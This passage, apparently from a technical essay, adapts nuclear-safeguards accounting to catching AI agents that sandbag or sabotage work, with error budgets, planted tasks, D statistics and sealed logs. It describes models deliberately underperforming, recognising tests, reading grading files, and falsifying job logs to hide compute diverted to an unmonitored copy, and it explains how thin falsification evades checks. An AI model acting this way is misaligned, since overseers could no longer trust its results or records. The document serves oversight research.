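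Larger models do fall below chance. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to score a stated fraction of their ability on four-option questions. When asked for 60%, they still got 98% and 92% of the answers right. When asked for 40%, they dropped to 22% and 13%, and their lowest score was 1.2%. Guessing would give 25%. The below-chance test would easily catch a score of 1.2%, but a saboteur trying to go unnoticed has no reason to score that low. It could fall from 90% to 88% and remain far above chance.

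Prompting is also a crude way to produce sandbagging. Gan and colleagues trained a small model on a weaker model's answers and could then set its score to within about two percentage points of a target. On multiple-choice questions, the trained model favoured one letter, which made the sandbagging detectable. When it made calls to software tools, its errors closely resembled those of the weaker model. Most agents' work is more like making tool calls than answering multiple-choice questions, so error patterns may be least informative for the work where an overseer most needs them.

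Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, propose a test that needs only a sequence of scores. In their model, an agent takes 50 tests of dangerous ability and chooses one of five actions in each. Every action has its own distribution of scores from 0 to 90. If the agent's total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down. Otherwise they release it, and it can act freely for a further period. An agent that wants high scores but also wants to be released will hold back. The test compares two explanations of its scores:

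> likelihood ratio = probability of the scores if the agent is weak / probability if it is sandbagging optimally

The evaluator rejects sandbagging when the ratio is high enough. The strongest action scores 90 in 75% of cases, and the weakest does so in 1%. When an optimal sandbagger would use the strongest action, a score of 90 is therefore 75 times more likely from the sandbagger than from an agent that can only use the weakest. When the sandbagger would also use the weakest action, the score is not evidence either way. In simulations, the test distinguished the two agents almost perfectly when the threshold was 500 points. With a threshold of 100 points, it became almost useless once the agent could expect even 100 further steps of freedom, because the best policy was then to act weak nearly all the time.

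Because sandbagging is also the hypothesis under test here, a 5% significance level means a 5% chance of clearing a real sandbagger, whereas in an accounting test it means a 5% chance of accusing an honest agent. The evaluator has to know the score distribution of every action, the threshold and period of freedom the agent expects, and what honest weakness looks like. For the test to work, the agent must also play the optimal policy, but Dyer and colleagues point out that an advanced agent might anticipate the test and sandbag in some other way.

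For ordinary work, counting right answers on planted tasks is more practical, but it requires many planted tasks. Suppose an honest agent gets 90% of them right and sabotage lowers this to 88%. By Şenol's formula, a test with a 5% false alarm rate and a 95% chance of detecting the sabotage needs about 2,640 planted tasks. If the overseer plants one task in twenty, the agent will have done nearly 53,000 tasks by the time the test has that many.

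This assumes that the agent treats planted tasks like any others. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, and the newest of each developer's closed models did best. If an agent recognised 80% of the planted tasks and completed them honestly, the visible fall would shrink from 2 points to 0.4, and the overseer would need about 62,000 planted tasks.

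Models that can recognise a test may not always try to, and may not act differently when they do. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of longer ones, with no systematic effect on the outcome. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites stronger evidence of an effect, from an experiment by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research. When the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, its covert misbehaviour increased. The safest planted tasks are probably real tasks from past work that someone trustworthy has already solved.

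### A copy of the agent after further training

Further training can bring out ability that a model has been hiding. The overseer copies the agent, trains the copy on correct solutions and uses the copy's performance as the baseline. This requires access to the model's weights and a supply of correct solutions, which can sometimes be very small. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls training on correct demonstrations the most widely adopted approach and reports that a few demonstrations are enough to recover hidden ability.

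Taylor and colleagues let their blue team train the models in the second phase of the game, which gave it another 80 person-hours. For each kind of task, the team trained them on a single correct solution from a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team correctly changed its verdict to sandbagging. It also cleared one of the honest models it had flagged. But it lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak, the other sandbagger, and finished with two of five right. Oak held back only on a set of hacking exercises. Training on other tasks had not improved its scores on those exercises, and the team ran out of time to train it on them directly.

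When the researchers later trained Oak on one of the hacking exercises, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The hidden cue raised it by only 13, so the training gain overstated the sabotage nearly threefold. Training also improved honest models, one of them by 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. If an overseer used that trained copy as the baseline, the honest original would appear to fall 10 points short on task after task. Training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at measuring it. Its success at removal may not carry over to agents that sandbag in pursuit of a goal, because the red team trained its models only to respond to a cue.

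There may be nobody who can supply a correct solution to an open-ended research problem. The alternative is reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score, but only among the approaches the model tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid good strategies on biosecurity and AI research tasks, and the models' ability stayed hidden through reinforcement learning. Training on good examples recovered it quickly. If neither the agent nor its copy ever tries its best approach, the two will perform alike and the residual will be close to zero.

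### Human experts

An expert working without AI help gives a baseline that no AI system has influenced, but this takes a lot of expert time. If the difference between the agent's result and an expert's on the same task has a standard deviation of σ, the overseer would need experts to repeat 1,082 tasks to detect a loss of 0.1σ per task. At a day each, that is almost five years of one person's work. The result would still be hard to interpret, since experts and agents also differ for reasons other than sabotage. An agent that is better than the experts could also deliberately lower its performance to their level without showing any shortfall.

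Experts' time is better spent making the other baselines more reliable. Experts can solve the tasks that the overseer plants, write the demonstrations for further training, and redo a small random sample of the agent's work to check that the planted tasks resemble it.

### Combining baselines

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide the best evidence for using more than one baseline. Their test of answer patterns missed most of the models that held back on everything, so they added a 40-item test that compared a model with its own earlier ability. This caught 84% of those runs, and together the two tests caught 94–97% of runs across all three kinds of sandbagging. The pattern test relies on other models and the ability test on the model's own past, so the same behaviour is less likely to escape both. The pattern test alone flags at least 10% of honest models, so the combination does too. The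 combination also needs a record from an earlier period when the model behaved honestly, and it has not been tested against a model trained to evade it.

A second baseline adds little if it shares the errors of the first. If each has a persistent error with standard deviation b, and the correlation between the errors is ρ, their average has an error of

> b√((1 + ρ)/2)

With independent errors this is 0.71b. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 0.97b, so the second baseline barely reduces the error. Two models from the same developer, trained on much the same data, might have errors correlated about this strongly.

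Averaging also understates the loss if the agent has contaminated only one baseline. If that baseline is completely contaminated and the other is clean, the average shows only half the loss. Keeping a separate account for each baseline and dividing the false alarm rate between them is safer. With two accounts at 2.5% each, the test on the agent's own record needs about 1,300 tasks to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss in the running example, compared with 1,082 at 5%.

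A practical rule is to list what could make each baseline wrong and choose at least two that share no cause of error. At least one should be a baseline that the agent's past behaviour could not have affected. The overseer fixes the chosen baselines before the test period begins, and investigates if the account based on any of them raises an alarm or if they disagree by more than their errors can explain.

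Suppose a coding agent matches its past record but gets 80% of the planted tasks right, while a copy trained on expert solutions gets 90%. The agent may have sandbagged from the start, or the training may have taught the copy something new. To find out, the overseer can give the same training to a model of similar ability that is known to be honest. If that model also gains about 10 points, the training probably explains the gap. If it gains only 2, the overseer should stop treating the agent's record as normal.

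## Building the error budget

A residual of 250 GPU-hours may be theft or an ordinary week's error. To tell which, the overseer needs to know how large the account's errors usually are. An error budget lists every source of error with an estimate of its size and combines them into one standard deviation for the whole account. The alarm threshold is a multiple of that figure.

### Random and persistent errors

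Burr and Hamada's *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data* distinguishes random errors, which affect the measurement of one item, from systematic, or persistent, errors, which affect many items until someone recalibrates the instrument. To classify an error, the overseer can ask whether the cause that made this week's figure too high will also make next week's too high. For example, a meter that runs slightly fast causes a persistent error, while a job that crashes before it writes its last log entry causes a random one.

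Some sources cause both random and systematic error. Job start-up time varies randomly from week to week, but if the overseer has also misjudged the average, that mistake recurs every week. If start-up takes 150 hours in a typical week, the overseer subtracts 150 hours from the residual and budgets only for the uncertainty in that number.

For the GPU-hour ledger, a budget might look like this, with invented figures in hours per week:

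| Source of error | Random | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that crash before their last log entry | 200 | 0 |
| GPUs that fail or restart | 200 | 0 |
| Unlogged start-up time | 100 | 80 |
| Calibration of the idle meter | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 300 | 100 |

The totals are smaller than the sums of the columns because independent errors partly cancel. Their squares add, so the random total is √(200² + 200² + 100²) = 300. Errors with a common cause, such as those from two meters that rely on the same faulty clock, add directly.

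The error for a single week is √(300² + 100²), or 316 hours, and the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 1.645 times that, or 520 hours. The 250 missing hours are well below that threshold.

### The variance of a sum

Over many weeks or tasks, the two kinds of error behave very differently. Write the residual for task i as δ + S + Rᵢ, where δ is the loss, S is the persistent error and Rᵢ is the random error. S has standard deviation b and is the same for every task. Each Rᵢ has standard deviation σ and is independent of the others. The sum over n tasks is then nδ + nS + (R₁ + … + Rₙ). The random errors contribute a variance of nσ². The persistent error is one number multiplied by n, so its standard deviation is nb and its variance is n²b²:

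> variance of the sum = nσ² + n²b²

Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the same formula for a sum of nuclear measurements. If n doubles, the first term doubles and the second quadruples. They are equal when n = σ²/b², and beyond that point the second term dominates. The detection probability becomes:

> detection probability = Φ(nδ/√(nσ² + n²b²) − 1.645)

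As n grows, this approaches Φ(δ/b − 1.645). The loss and the persistent error both grow in proportion to n, so a longer record doesn't improve their ratio.

In the running example, let b = 0.05σ. If σ is one hour, the baseline is typically wrong by three minutes per task, while the agent wastes six minutes.

| Tasks summed (n) | Random error only | With b = 0.05σ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 23% |
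| 400 | 64% | 41% |
| 1,082 | 95% | 53% |
| 4,330 | over 99% | 61% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 62% |
| No limit | 100% | 64% |

The 64% ceiling is an average over all the baselines the overseer might have. After enough tasks, the random error hardly matters and the alarm threshold settles at 4.9 minutes per task. Six minutes of sabotage per task exceeds that threshold unless the baseline is wrong by more than about a minute in the agent's favour, which happens 36% of the time. An overseer with such a baseline will probably never detect the sabotage, however long the record.

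For the ceiling to reach 95%, b must be at most δ/3.29, or about 0.03σ. This sets a minimum number of reference tasks. A baseline averaged over m honest tasks has an error of σ/√m, which persists because the overseer subtracts the same average every time. With 400 reference tasks, b is 0.05σ, and with 1,082 it is 0.03σ. With 2,500 it is 0.02σ, and the test reaches 95% after about 1,910 tasks.

Persistent error also makes sabotage harder to detect in the ledger. Suppose an agent siphons 200 GPU-hours a week, or 10,400 in a year. Over 52 weeks the random error grows to 300 × √52 = 2,163 hours and the persistent error to 100 × 52 = 5,200 hours, which combine in quadrature to 5,632 hours. The chance of detection is 58%, compared with over 99% if there were only random error.

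### The Karlsruhe reference plant

In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985) worked out a full error budget for a reference design of a large reprocessing plant, using a simplified model of its measurements. The plant handles 1,000 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 10 tonnes of plutonium, and closes a balance every five working days. Each day it receives three batches of 16.73 kg of plutonium, ships two of 25 kg and discards 0.2 kg as waste. The measurement of each batch has a random error and a persistent error, each 1% for inputs, 0.2% for products and 25% for waste.

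Over 60 periods, or 300 working days, their figures give this budget:

| Source | Plutonium measured | Random error | Persistent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 15,057 kg | 5.0 kg | 150.6 kg |
| Products | 15,000 kg | 1.2 kg | 30.0 kg |
| Waste | 60 kg | 0.9 kg | 15.0 kg |
| Opening and closing stock | 451 kg each | 3.0 kg | 0 kg |
| Total | | 6.0 kg | 154.3 kg |

The combined standard deviation is 154.38 kg, and the persistent error in the inputs accounts for 95% of the variance. The random and persistent errors are the same size for a single batch, but after 900 input batches the persistent error is 30 times as large as the random error.

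Stock contributes little error. Each closing stock is also the opening stock of the next period, so the 59 measurements between the first and the last cancel out of the sum. Persistent errors cancel too, because an instrument that reads 1% high does so at both the start and the end.

Avenhaus and colleagues also calculated what the total error would be if the plant recalibrated every instrument after each period. The persistent errors would then vary from period to period and partly cancel, and the total would fall to 20.8 kg. This calculation optimistically assumes that persistent errors in stock remain negligible, even though the opening and closing readings would no longer share the same error.

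Both figures are large compared with 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium. If a thief took 8 kg over the 300 days, a test on the total with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the theft 5.6% of the time without recalibration and 10% of the time with it. The loss would have to be 508 kg without recalibration, or 68 kg with it, for a 95% chance of detection. If the thief took all 8 kg in one five-day period, a test on that period's balance alone would detect the theft 64% of the time, because the error for a single period is 4 kg.

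### Can accounting protect a large plant?

In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) argues that large plants can't meet the IAEA's goal. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, one significant quantity (8 kg) is about 0.1% of the plutonium processed in a year, while measurement errors at such plants are typically around 1%. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT estimated that annual accounts at Rokkasho could reliably detect only losses above 246 kg, or over 30 significant quantities. Lyman found little sign of progress after that, since the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was still 1% in 2001.

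Lyman also doubts how well more frequent balances work in practice. A full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so frequent balances have to rely on less accurate measurements of material still in the process. At THORP, where the operator had described its frequent accounting as fully operational, the leak of plutonium solution went unnoticed for eight months, by which time the lost solution contained about 190 kg of plutonium.

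Bonner and colleagues, who work at the IAEA and a German research centre, accept that large plants can't reduce the error to the 2.4 kg that the goal requires, so a slow loss of 8 kg over a year won't have a high chance of detection. But they regard accounting as one of several measures. Frequent balances are very likely to reveal a theft that takes hours or days. Process monitoring might show that someone is running the plant abnormally, and cameras and radiation detectors can monitor for material leaving.

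This is a reasonable case for using several safeguards, but it doesn't answer Lyman's objection about slow theft. Bonner and colleagues say the detection probability of cameras and similar measures is hard to quantify, so nobody can show how much of the gap these measures close. An AI developer that relies on monitoring to catch what its accounts miss would have the same problem unless it tested the monitoring separately.

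### Errors missing from the budget

An error budget includes only the errors that somebody thought of. Lyman describes a Japanese fuel plant where plutonium powder gradually built up on the equipment, which looks just like a protracted theft in the accounts. By 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for had reached 69 kg. The instrument for measuring the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the theft of a significant quantity. In 1996, after spending $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, the operator announced that it had reduced the material unaccounted for to less than 10 kg.

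Inspectors look for errors missing from the budget by comparing it with the scatter of real measurements. For one method of measuring uranium enrichment from gamma rays, itemised budgets predicted a random error of up to about 1%. When inspectors and plant operators measured the same drums, their results implied 2–4%, according to Burr, Bonner and colleagues in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. Specialists call the unexplained part "dark uncertainty".

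Repeated measurements can also separate the two kinds of error if they span several calibration periods, because the persistent error has only one value in each period. The scatter within a period gives an estimate of σ², the variance of the random error. The averages of different periods, each based on m measurements, have a variance of b² + σ²/m, so subtracting σ²/m leaves an estimate of b².

Even with data from several periods, the error estimates are rough. In simulations by Bonner and colleagues with five groups of ten measurements, the estimate of the random error was typically off by 11% and the estimate of the persistent error by about 50%. If the overseer in the running example believed that b was 0.025σ when it was really 0.05σ, the false alarm rate would eventually rise from 5% to 21%. Burr and Hamada propose using an initial period without losses to improve the estimates.

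### Errors made by graders

When nobody can measure an agent's work directly, a person or another model has to judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, and models were then given 92 pairs and asked which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing.

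The effect of such mistakes on an accounting test depends on whether they are random. Suppose a grader compares each piece of the agent's work with reference work of the same quality. An honest agent wins half the comparisons, and sabotage lowers this to 45%. A single result has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the fall is 0.1 standard deviations, as in the running example, and a perfect grader would need about 1,082 comparisons. Now let the grader be right with probability a, with independent mistakes that are equally likely in either direction. A true win rate of p then appears as:

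> measured win rate = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(p − 0.5)

If a grader is right with probability a, the measured fall is 2a − 1 times the true fall, so the test needs 1/(2a − 1)² times as many comparisons. That factor is about 3.4 for a grader that is right 77% of the time, which brings the total to 3,700 comparisons. For a grader that is right 60% of the time, the factor is 25 and the total is 27,000.

These factors are approximate. Each model's score in *TASTE* is uncertain by about ten percentage points. At a score of 70%, the factor would be about 6, and at 50% no number of comparisons would be enough. The human figure came from combining the scores of different researchers. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The calculation also treats the experts' labels as correct, although each came from a single expert who may have been wrong. But the benchmark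 kept only pairs with a clear gap in quality, and a grader of ordinary work would face many closer cases.

Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even when they were instructed not to. If a grader consistently favours one kind of work, that bias is a persistent error that more comparisons won't remove.

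Better procedure can reduce random mistakes. When the researchers first scored proposals alone, they agreed with one another 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, their most confident judgements agreed with other researchers' 68% of the time. The factor is about 8 at 68% agreement and close to 300 at 53%. But fewer than a fifth of the judgements after discussion were this confident, so the overseer would have to leave much of the agent's work ungraded.

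### Honest variation between runs

Agents' performance also varies between attempts without any intent to deceive. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models six times each on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and a model counted as reliable on a group if it answered all four correctly every time. On average, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model failed on every run, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

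The share of failures that were consistent differed greatly between models. Over four attempts at each question, GPT-6.2 Astra failed 2.1% of the questions every time and 2.5% at least once, so its failures were almost entirely consistent. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, failed 14.6% every time and 39.1% at least once.

Repeating tasks is a poor way to estimate a baseline when an agent fails consistently on the same ones. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly over 3,264 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 0.5 percentage points. The published margin is 1.5 points because attempts at the same question, or at close variants of it, tend to succeed or fail together. An overseer with a budget for 3,000 reference runs would get a more precise estimate from 3,000 different tasks than from 500 tasks repeated six times.

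An honest model can also fail a question that looks trivial. Kelly and colleagues report a spatial puzzle with four variants, one of which 15 of the 18 models failed. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11. A reviewer who saw one strong model fail that variant might suspect sandbagging, but the other models' failures suggest an innocent explanation.

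Changes in how a company runs a model belong in the budget too. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 91.7% at its highest reasoning effort and 79.3% at low effort. If a company lowered the setting to save money and kept the old baseline, the agent's performance would appear to drop by about 12 points.

These figures probably overstate the variation in simple work, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had failed. They also don't cover long tasks, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. An overseer would have to measure how much agents vary on such tasks, using the kind of work the agent actually does.

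### Reducing persistent error

Recalibration helps if each calibration has a new, independent error. With k equal calibration periods, the persistent term falls from n²b² to n²b²/k. In the GPU-hour ledger, recalibrating every quarter raises the chance of detecting the siphon within a year from 58% to 92%, and recalibrating every four weeks raises it to 99%. The overseer could calibrate the meters by running jobs of known length. Calibrating measures of work quality requires a reference that is independent of the agent's recent output.

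When the persistent error comes from having too few reference tasks, recalibration can require many more of them. In the running example, with a new baseline every 100 tasks, the chance of detection would reach 95% after about 1,350 tasks. But each baseline with an error of 0.05σ takes 400 reference tasks, so the overseer would need four reference tasks per agent task. Pooling all the reference tasks into one baseline would work equally well.

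Rotating graders spreads the work among judges with different biases. As with averaged baselines, the gain depends on the correlation ρ between those biases. If k graders each assess an equal share, the persistent error becomes:

> b√((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

With four graders whose biases are independent, b falls from 0.05σ to 0.025σ, and the ceiling on detection in the running example rises from 64% to 99%. If the biases have a correlation of 0.5, the ceiling rises only to 81%. Models from different companies may well share biases, since in *Humanity's First Exam* they tended to fail on the same questions. Including human graders can make the biases more varied. The overseer should assign graders at random, so that no grader always judges the same kind of work.

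Paired comparisons remove some persistent errors by subtraction. Burr and Hamada describe two volume measurements in the same tank, whose shared error cancels in the difference. For an agent, the same grader can score its work and a reference solution to the same task without knowing which is which. A grader who is too strict lowers both scores equally, and a hard task affects both. *TASTE* averaged the models' preferences over both orders of each pair, and an overseer should do the same to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

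Pairing can also reduce random error, but only if the two scores tend to rise and fall together. If each has variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, the running example needs about 430 tasks instead of 1,082, assuming no persistent error. With no correlation it needs about 2,160, because the reference adds its own random error to the agent's.

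Comparing the two solutions doesn't cancel a grader's preference for a style that only one of them has, or an honest difference in ability between the agent and whoever wrote the reference solution. The overseer can estimate that difference by making the same comparison on work from a period when the agent was known to be honest, and then test whether the gap has widened.

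## Checking records that the agent could falsify

The tests described so far work only if the ledger entries are true. Suppose an agent diverts 1,344 GPU-hours in a week, enough to keep an unmonitored eight-GPU copy of a model running. With accurate records and no other errors, the ledger shows 1,344 hours unaccounted for, far above the 520-hour threshold from the error budget. But if the agent can edit the job log, it can add 1,000 false hours to approved jobs. The ledger then shows only 344 hours unaccounted for, and the test raises no alarm.

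Nuclear inspectors also have to check records that could be falsified, because at every plant the operator measures the material and keeps the books. Bonner and colleagues describe how inspectors remeasure a random sample of the operator's items and compare the results with the operator's figures.

### Two ways to hide a theft

A thief can keep accurate records and hope that measurement error will hide the gap in the material balance. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF", and the tests in the earlier sections are meant to detect it. In "diversion into D", the thief takes material from a container but leaves its recorded amount unchanged, so the balance still closes. Only a new measurement of the container can reveal the theft. The agent in the example used both methods, hiding 1,000 hours in false entries and leaving 344 in the gap.

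The agency also warns about "MUF tuners", entries such as discards and transfers to waste that an operator can adjust to produce whatever MUF it wants if nobody verifies them. An AI agent could do the same with hours written off to crashed jobs.

An error budget does not protect against false entries. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) distinguishes measurement errors, which are differences between the measured value and the true one, from mistakes, which are differences between the recorded value and the measured one. The budget covers only measurement errors, so the overseer has to check separately that the logged values match the meter's readings.

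### The D statistic and MUF minus D

Inspectors test for a pattern of false entries with the D statistic, which projects the differences in the sample onto all the items. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, define it as:

> D = N × (average of O − I over the sample)

Here N is the number of items, O is the operator's figure for an item and I is the inspector's. Both parties measured the same item, so its true value cancels out of the difference. If the sample contains n items, then:

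> variance of D = N²(σ²/n + b²)

In this formula, σ² is the sum of the operator's and the inspector's random error variances, and b² is the sum of their persistent error variances. As before, more checks reduce only the random part. If errors grow with item size, variation in size also adds to the variance. In an example by Burr and colleagues, where item sizes vary by 50%, the standard deviation of D is 15% larger than the formula gives. Computing jobs can last minutes or weeks, so an overseer would need to correct for this variation.

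Inspectors can also subtract D from MUF. Each difference has the same sign in D as its entry has in the balance. The balance subtracts approved hours because they are an output, so overstating them by 1,000 makes D equal to −1,000. In the example, MUF minus D is 344 + 1,000 = 1,344 hours, the full amount siphoned. The result is the same however the agent divides the loss between the gap and the false entries, because MUF minus D is the balance recalculated from the inspector's measurements. The IAEA says MUF minus D can support the detection of either kind of diversion when inspectors have measured most of the major groups of items.

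The inspector's figures can't simply replace the operator's, because inspectors check only a sample and often use portable instruments that are less accurate. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a 1987 conference paper from Los Alamos, points out that falsification increases the spread of D and MUF minus D, because both depend on which falsified items happen to be in the sample. Detection probabilities calculated from the spread of unfalsified data can therefore be far too high.

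For example, suppose a log has 1,000 records, the checking error is one hour per record, and the overseer checks 100 records. With no persistent error, the standard deviation of D is 100 hours. If an agent has overstated 20 records by 50 hours each, 12% of such samples contain none of the false records, and D does not reveal the overstatement, even though the total of 1,000 hours is ten standard deviations and makes detection look certain.

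An overseer can also repeat these checks over time and test the results as a sequence. *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, a 1989 Los Alamos report on a plant that makes fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides, found that many methods for testing a sequence of MUFs also work on a sequence of MUF minus D. The overseer can therefore use the same sequential test on verified and unverified residuals.

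### Gross, partial and bias defects

The IAEA calls a significant difference between the declared and the verified amount a defect, and its glossary distinguishes three sizes. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction of it remains. In a bias defect, the operator has slightly falsified the item so that only a small fraction is missing. In a job log, a gross defect might be a recorded job that never ran, a partial defect a job that ran for half the recorded time, and a bias defect a job that ran for a few minutes less than recorded.

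An agent can hide the same total theft in a few large falsehoods or many small ones. For example, to hide 100 stolen GPU-hours in a log of 1,000 five-hour jobs, it could invent 20 jobs or add six minutes to the recorded time of every job.

To catch the invented jobs, the overseer only has to pick one of them and see that it never ran. With n records checked at random out of N, any given false record stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If there are r false records, and we treat their chances as independent, the sample misses all of them with probability (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β, the acceptable chance of a miss, and solving for n gives:

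> n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))

This is the IAEA formula used earlier to choose jobs for inspection. With N = 1,000, r = 20 and β = 0.05, it gives about 139 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The exact calculation, which allows for sampling without replacement, gives 138. The overseer would need about 30 checks if there were 100 false records, 451 if there were five, and 950 if there were only one.

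If reviewers recognise only half of the false records they check, the 139 checks become 278.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a possible international limit on AI training. A developer evading the limit might split a large training run among about 130 groups of 16 chips, each hidden behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Parshall estimates that 235,000 sites in the United States could hide such a group. Inspectors would need fewer than 3,000 random visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one group within two years. This is consistent with the formula, which gives about 5,300 visits over the two years, or 2.3% of the sites.

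Checking records one at a time does not work against the agent that adds six minutes to every job. If the checking error has a standard deviation of one hour, the false addition is 0.1 standard deviations. Burr and colleagues describe a test that flags a record when the difference between the recorded and checked times exceeds three standard deviations. It would flag 0.13% of honest records and 0.19% of falsified ones.

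The overseer has to average the differences instead. The calculation is the same as in the running example. With 5% false alarms, a 95% chance of detection takes 1,082 checks, but there are only 1,000 records, and checking all of them gives a 94% chance. If the overseer can halve the checking error, six minutes becomes 0.2 of the error rather than 0.1, and 271 checks are enough for a 95% chance.

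When falsification is spread thinly, precise checks are therefore more useful than numerous ones. Measuring each record four times would also halve the random error, but 271 records would then take 1,084 measurements, so the overseer would save no work. The overseer needs a better instrument to save work, and the instrument's persistent error must also stay within the error budget's limit of δ/3.29, which is about two minutes per job here.

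Partial defects can be nearly as hard to find. If the agent overstated 100 jobs by one hour each, a three-hour threshold would flag only about 2% of the false records that the overseer checked.

The IAEA deals with this by dividing its sample among methods suited to each kind of defect. An overseer could do the same by checking many records only to confirm that the job ran, and precisely timing a smaller number of jobs. The overseer should freeze the log before drawing the sample, because an agent that knew which records would be checked could falsify the others.

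To set the thresholds, the overseer also needs an estimate of the checking error. Inspectors get this from paired measurements at earlier inspections. Bonner and colleagues note that the standard method assumes nobody falsified the earlier data. If an agent had inflated its records in only some periods, the persistent error would look larger than it is, and the overseer would set the threshold too high.

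### Logs that the agent does not write

An AI agent usually produces a record of its own actions, called a trajectory, which lists its reasoning, its commands and their results. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records an agent's behaviour independently of the trajectory. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and logs all network traffic and system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the operating system. From these logs it lists the commands that the agent and its subprocesses ran, the files they opened and the hosts they contacted.

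A trajectory can omit much of what happened even when the agent is honest. In one run, the trajectory recorded a single piece of code, while the system log showed 35 connections to a database of publications. Bühler and colleagues also describe a malicious script that uploads the user's private keys. The trajectory contains one successful command, while the system log shows a program opening the key file and connecting to an outside server.

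They ran three models on 77 tasks, three times each, and examined the 88 combinations of model and task in which all three runs passed the benchmark's tests. In 16 of them (18%), at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, most often network access that nobody had requested. In six (7%), all involving DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent read the files used to grade it. In 15 (17%), the agent reached the result without following the guidance supplied for the task, and in two of those it ran the benchmark's solution script.

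These figures count a combination if any of its three runs was at fault. For single runs, the share with unrelated activity is between 6% and 18%. Much of this activity was harmless, such as extra web searches, and none of it shows that an agent was sabotaging its work. But an agent that has read the grading files can earn a perfect score without doing the work properly, so the overseer can't rely on the score alone.

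Logs like these could make sampling unnecessary for detecting gross defects, because a program can check whether all 1,000 recorded jobs ran. They could also expose the extra six minutes in a single record, if they used an independent clock accurate to a few seconds. Even with such logs, the overseer would need to know what the jobs were for.

System logs also have weaknesses. In a separate test with malicious instructions, *AgentSpy* detected 14 of the 18 attacks that the agent carried out and raised no false alarms in 32 runs without an attack. All four misses involved a script that added a hostile address to a code repository's settings. The change stayed inside the agent's permitted workspace, and none of the rules covered it. The monitoring software also runs inside the same virtual machine as the agent, and the system copies the logs out after the run. Bühler and colleagues assumed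 that the agent software was benign and did not test an agent that tried to alter the logs. Sending each entry out of the machine as it is written would be safer against a saboteur.

### Reruns and independent grading

When an agent reports the result of an experiment, the overseer can rerun the saved code on the saved data and compare the new result with the reported one. This is the closest equivalent to re-measuring a container. A trusted program should do the rerun, because the agent might repeat the falsification.

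Having an agent redo a whole task is a much less precise check. *AgentSpy* scores the similarity of repeated runs from 0 to 1, based on how closely they match in the proportions of commands, files and hosts they use. For GPT-5.6 Terra, three runs of the same task had an average similarity of only 0.60, compared with 0.30 when the set included runs of a very different task. This difference is enough to choose which run to review first, but an honest agent's runs vary far too much for a small discrepancy to be evidence of dishonesty.

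When the record is a judgement of quality, the overseer can have an independent grader score a sample of the work without seeing the agent's own score. The difference between the two scores replaces O − I, and D estimates how much the agent has inflated its scores overall. Thin falsification is most dangerous here because graders are much less precise than clocks. If the two scores typically differ by 10 points on honest work and the agent adds one point to every score, the overseer again needs 1,082 checks. Having four graders with independent errors score each piece of work could reduce that to 271 pieces.

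### Sealed logs

Once inspectors have verified a container's contents, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, though the seal does not prevent opening. If the seal is intact at the next inspection, they can carry the verified amount forward and reduce the need to measure it again. The IAEA requires inspectors to examine the seal, how it is attached, and the container, since a thief might get in elsewhere without breaking the seal.

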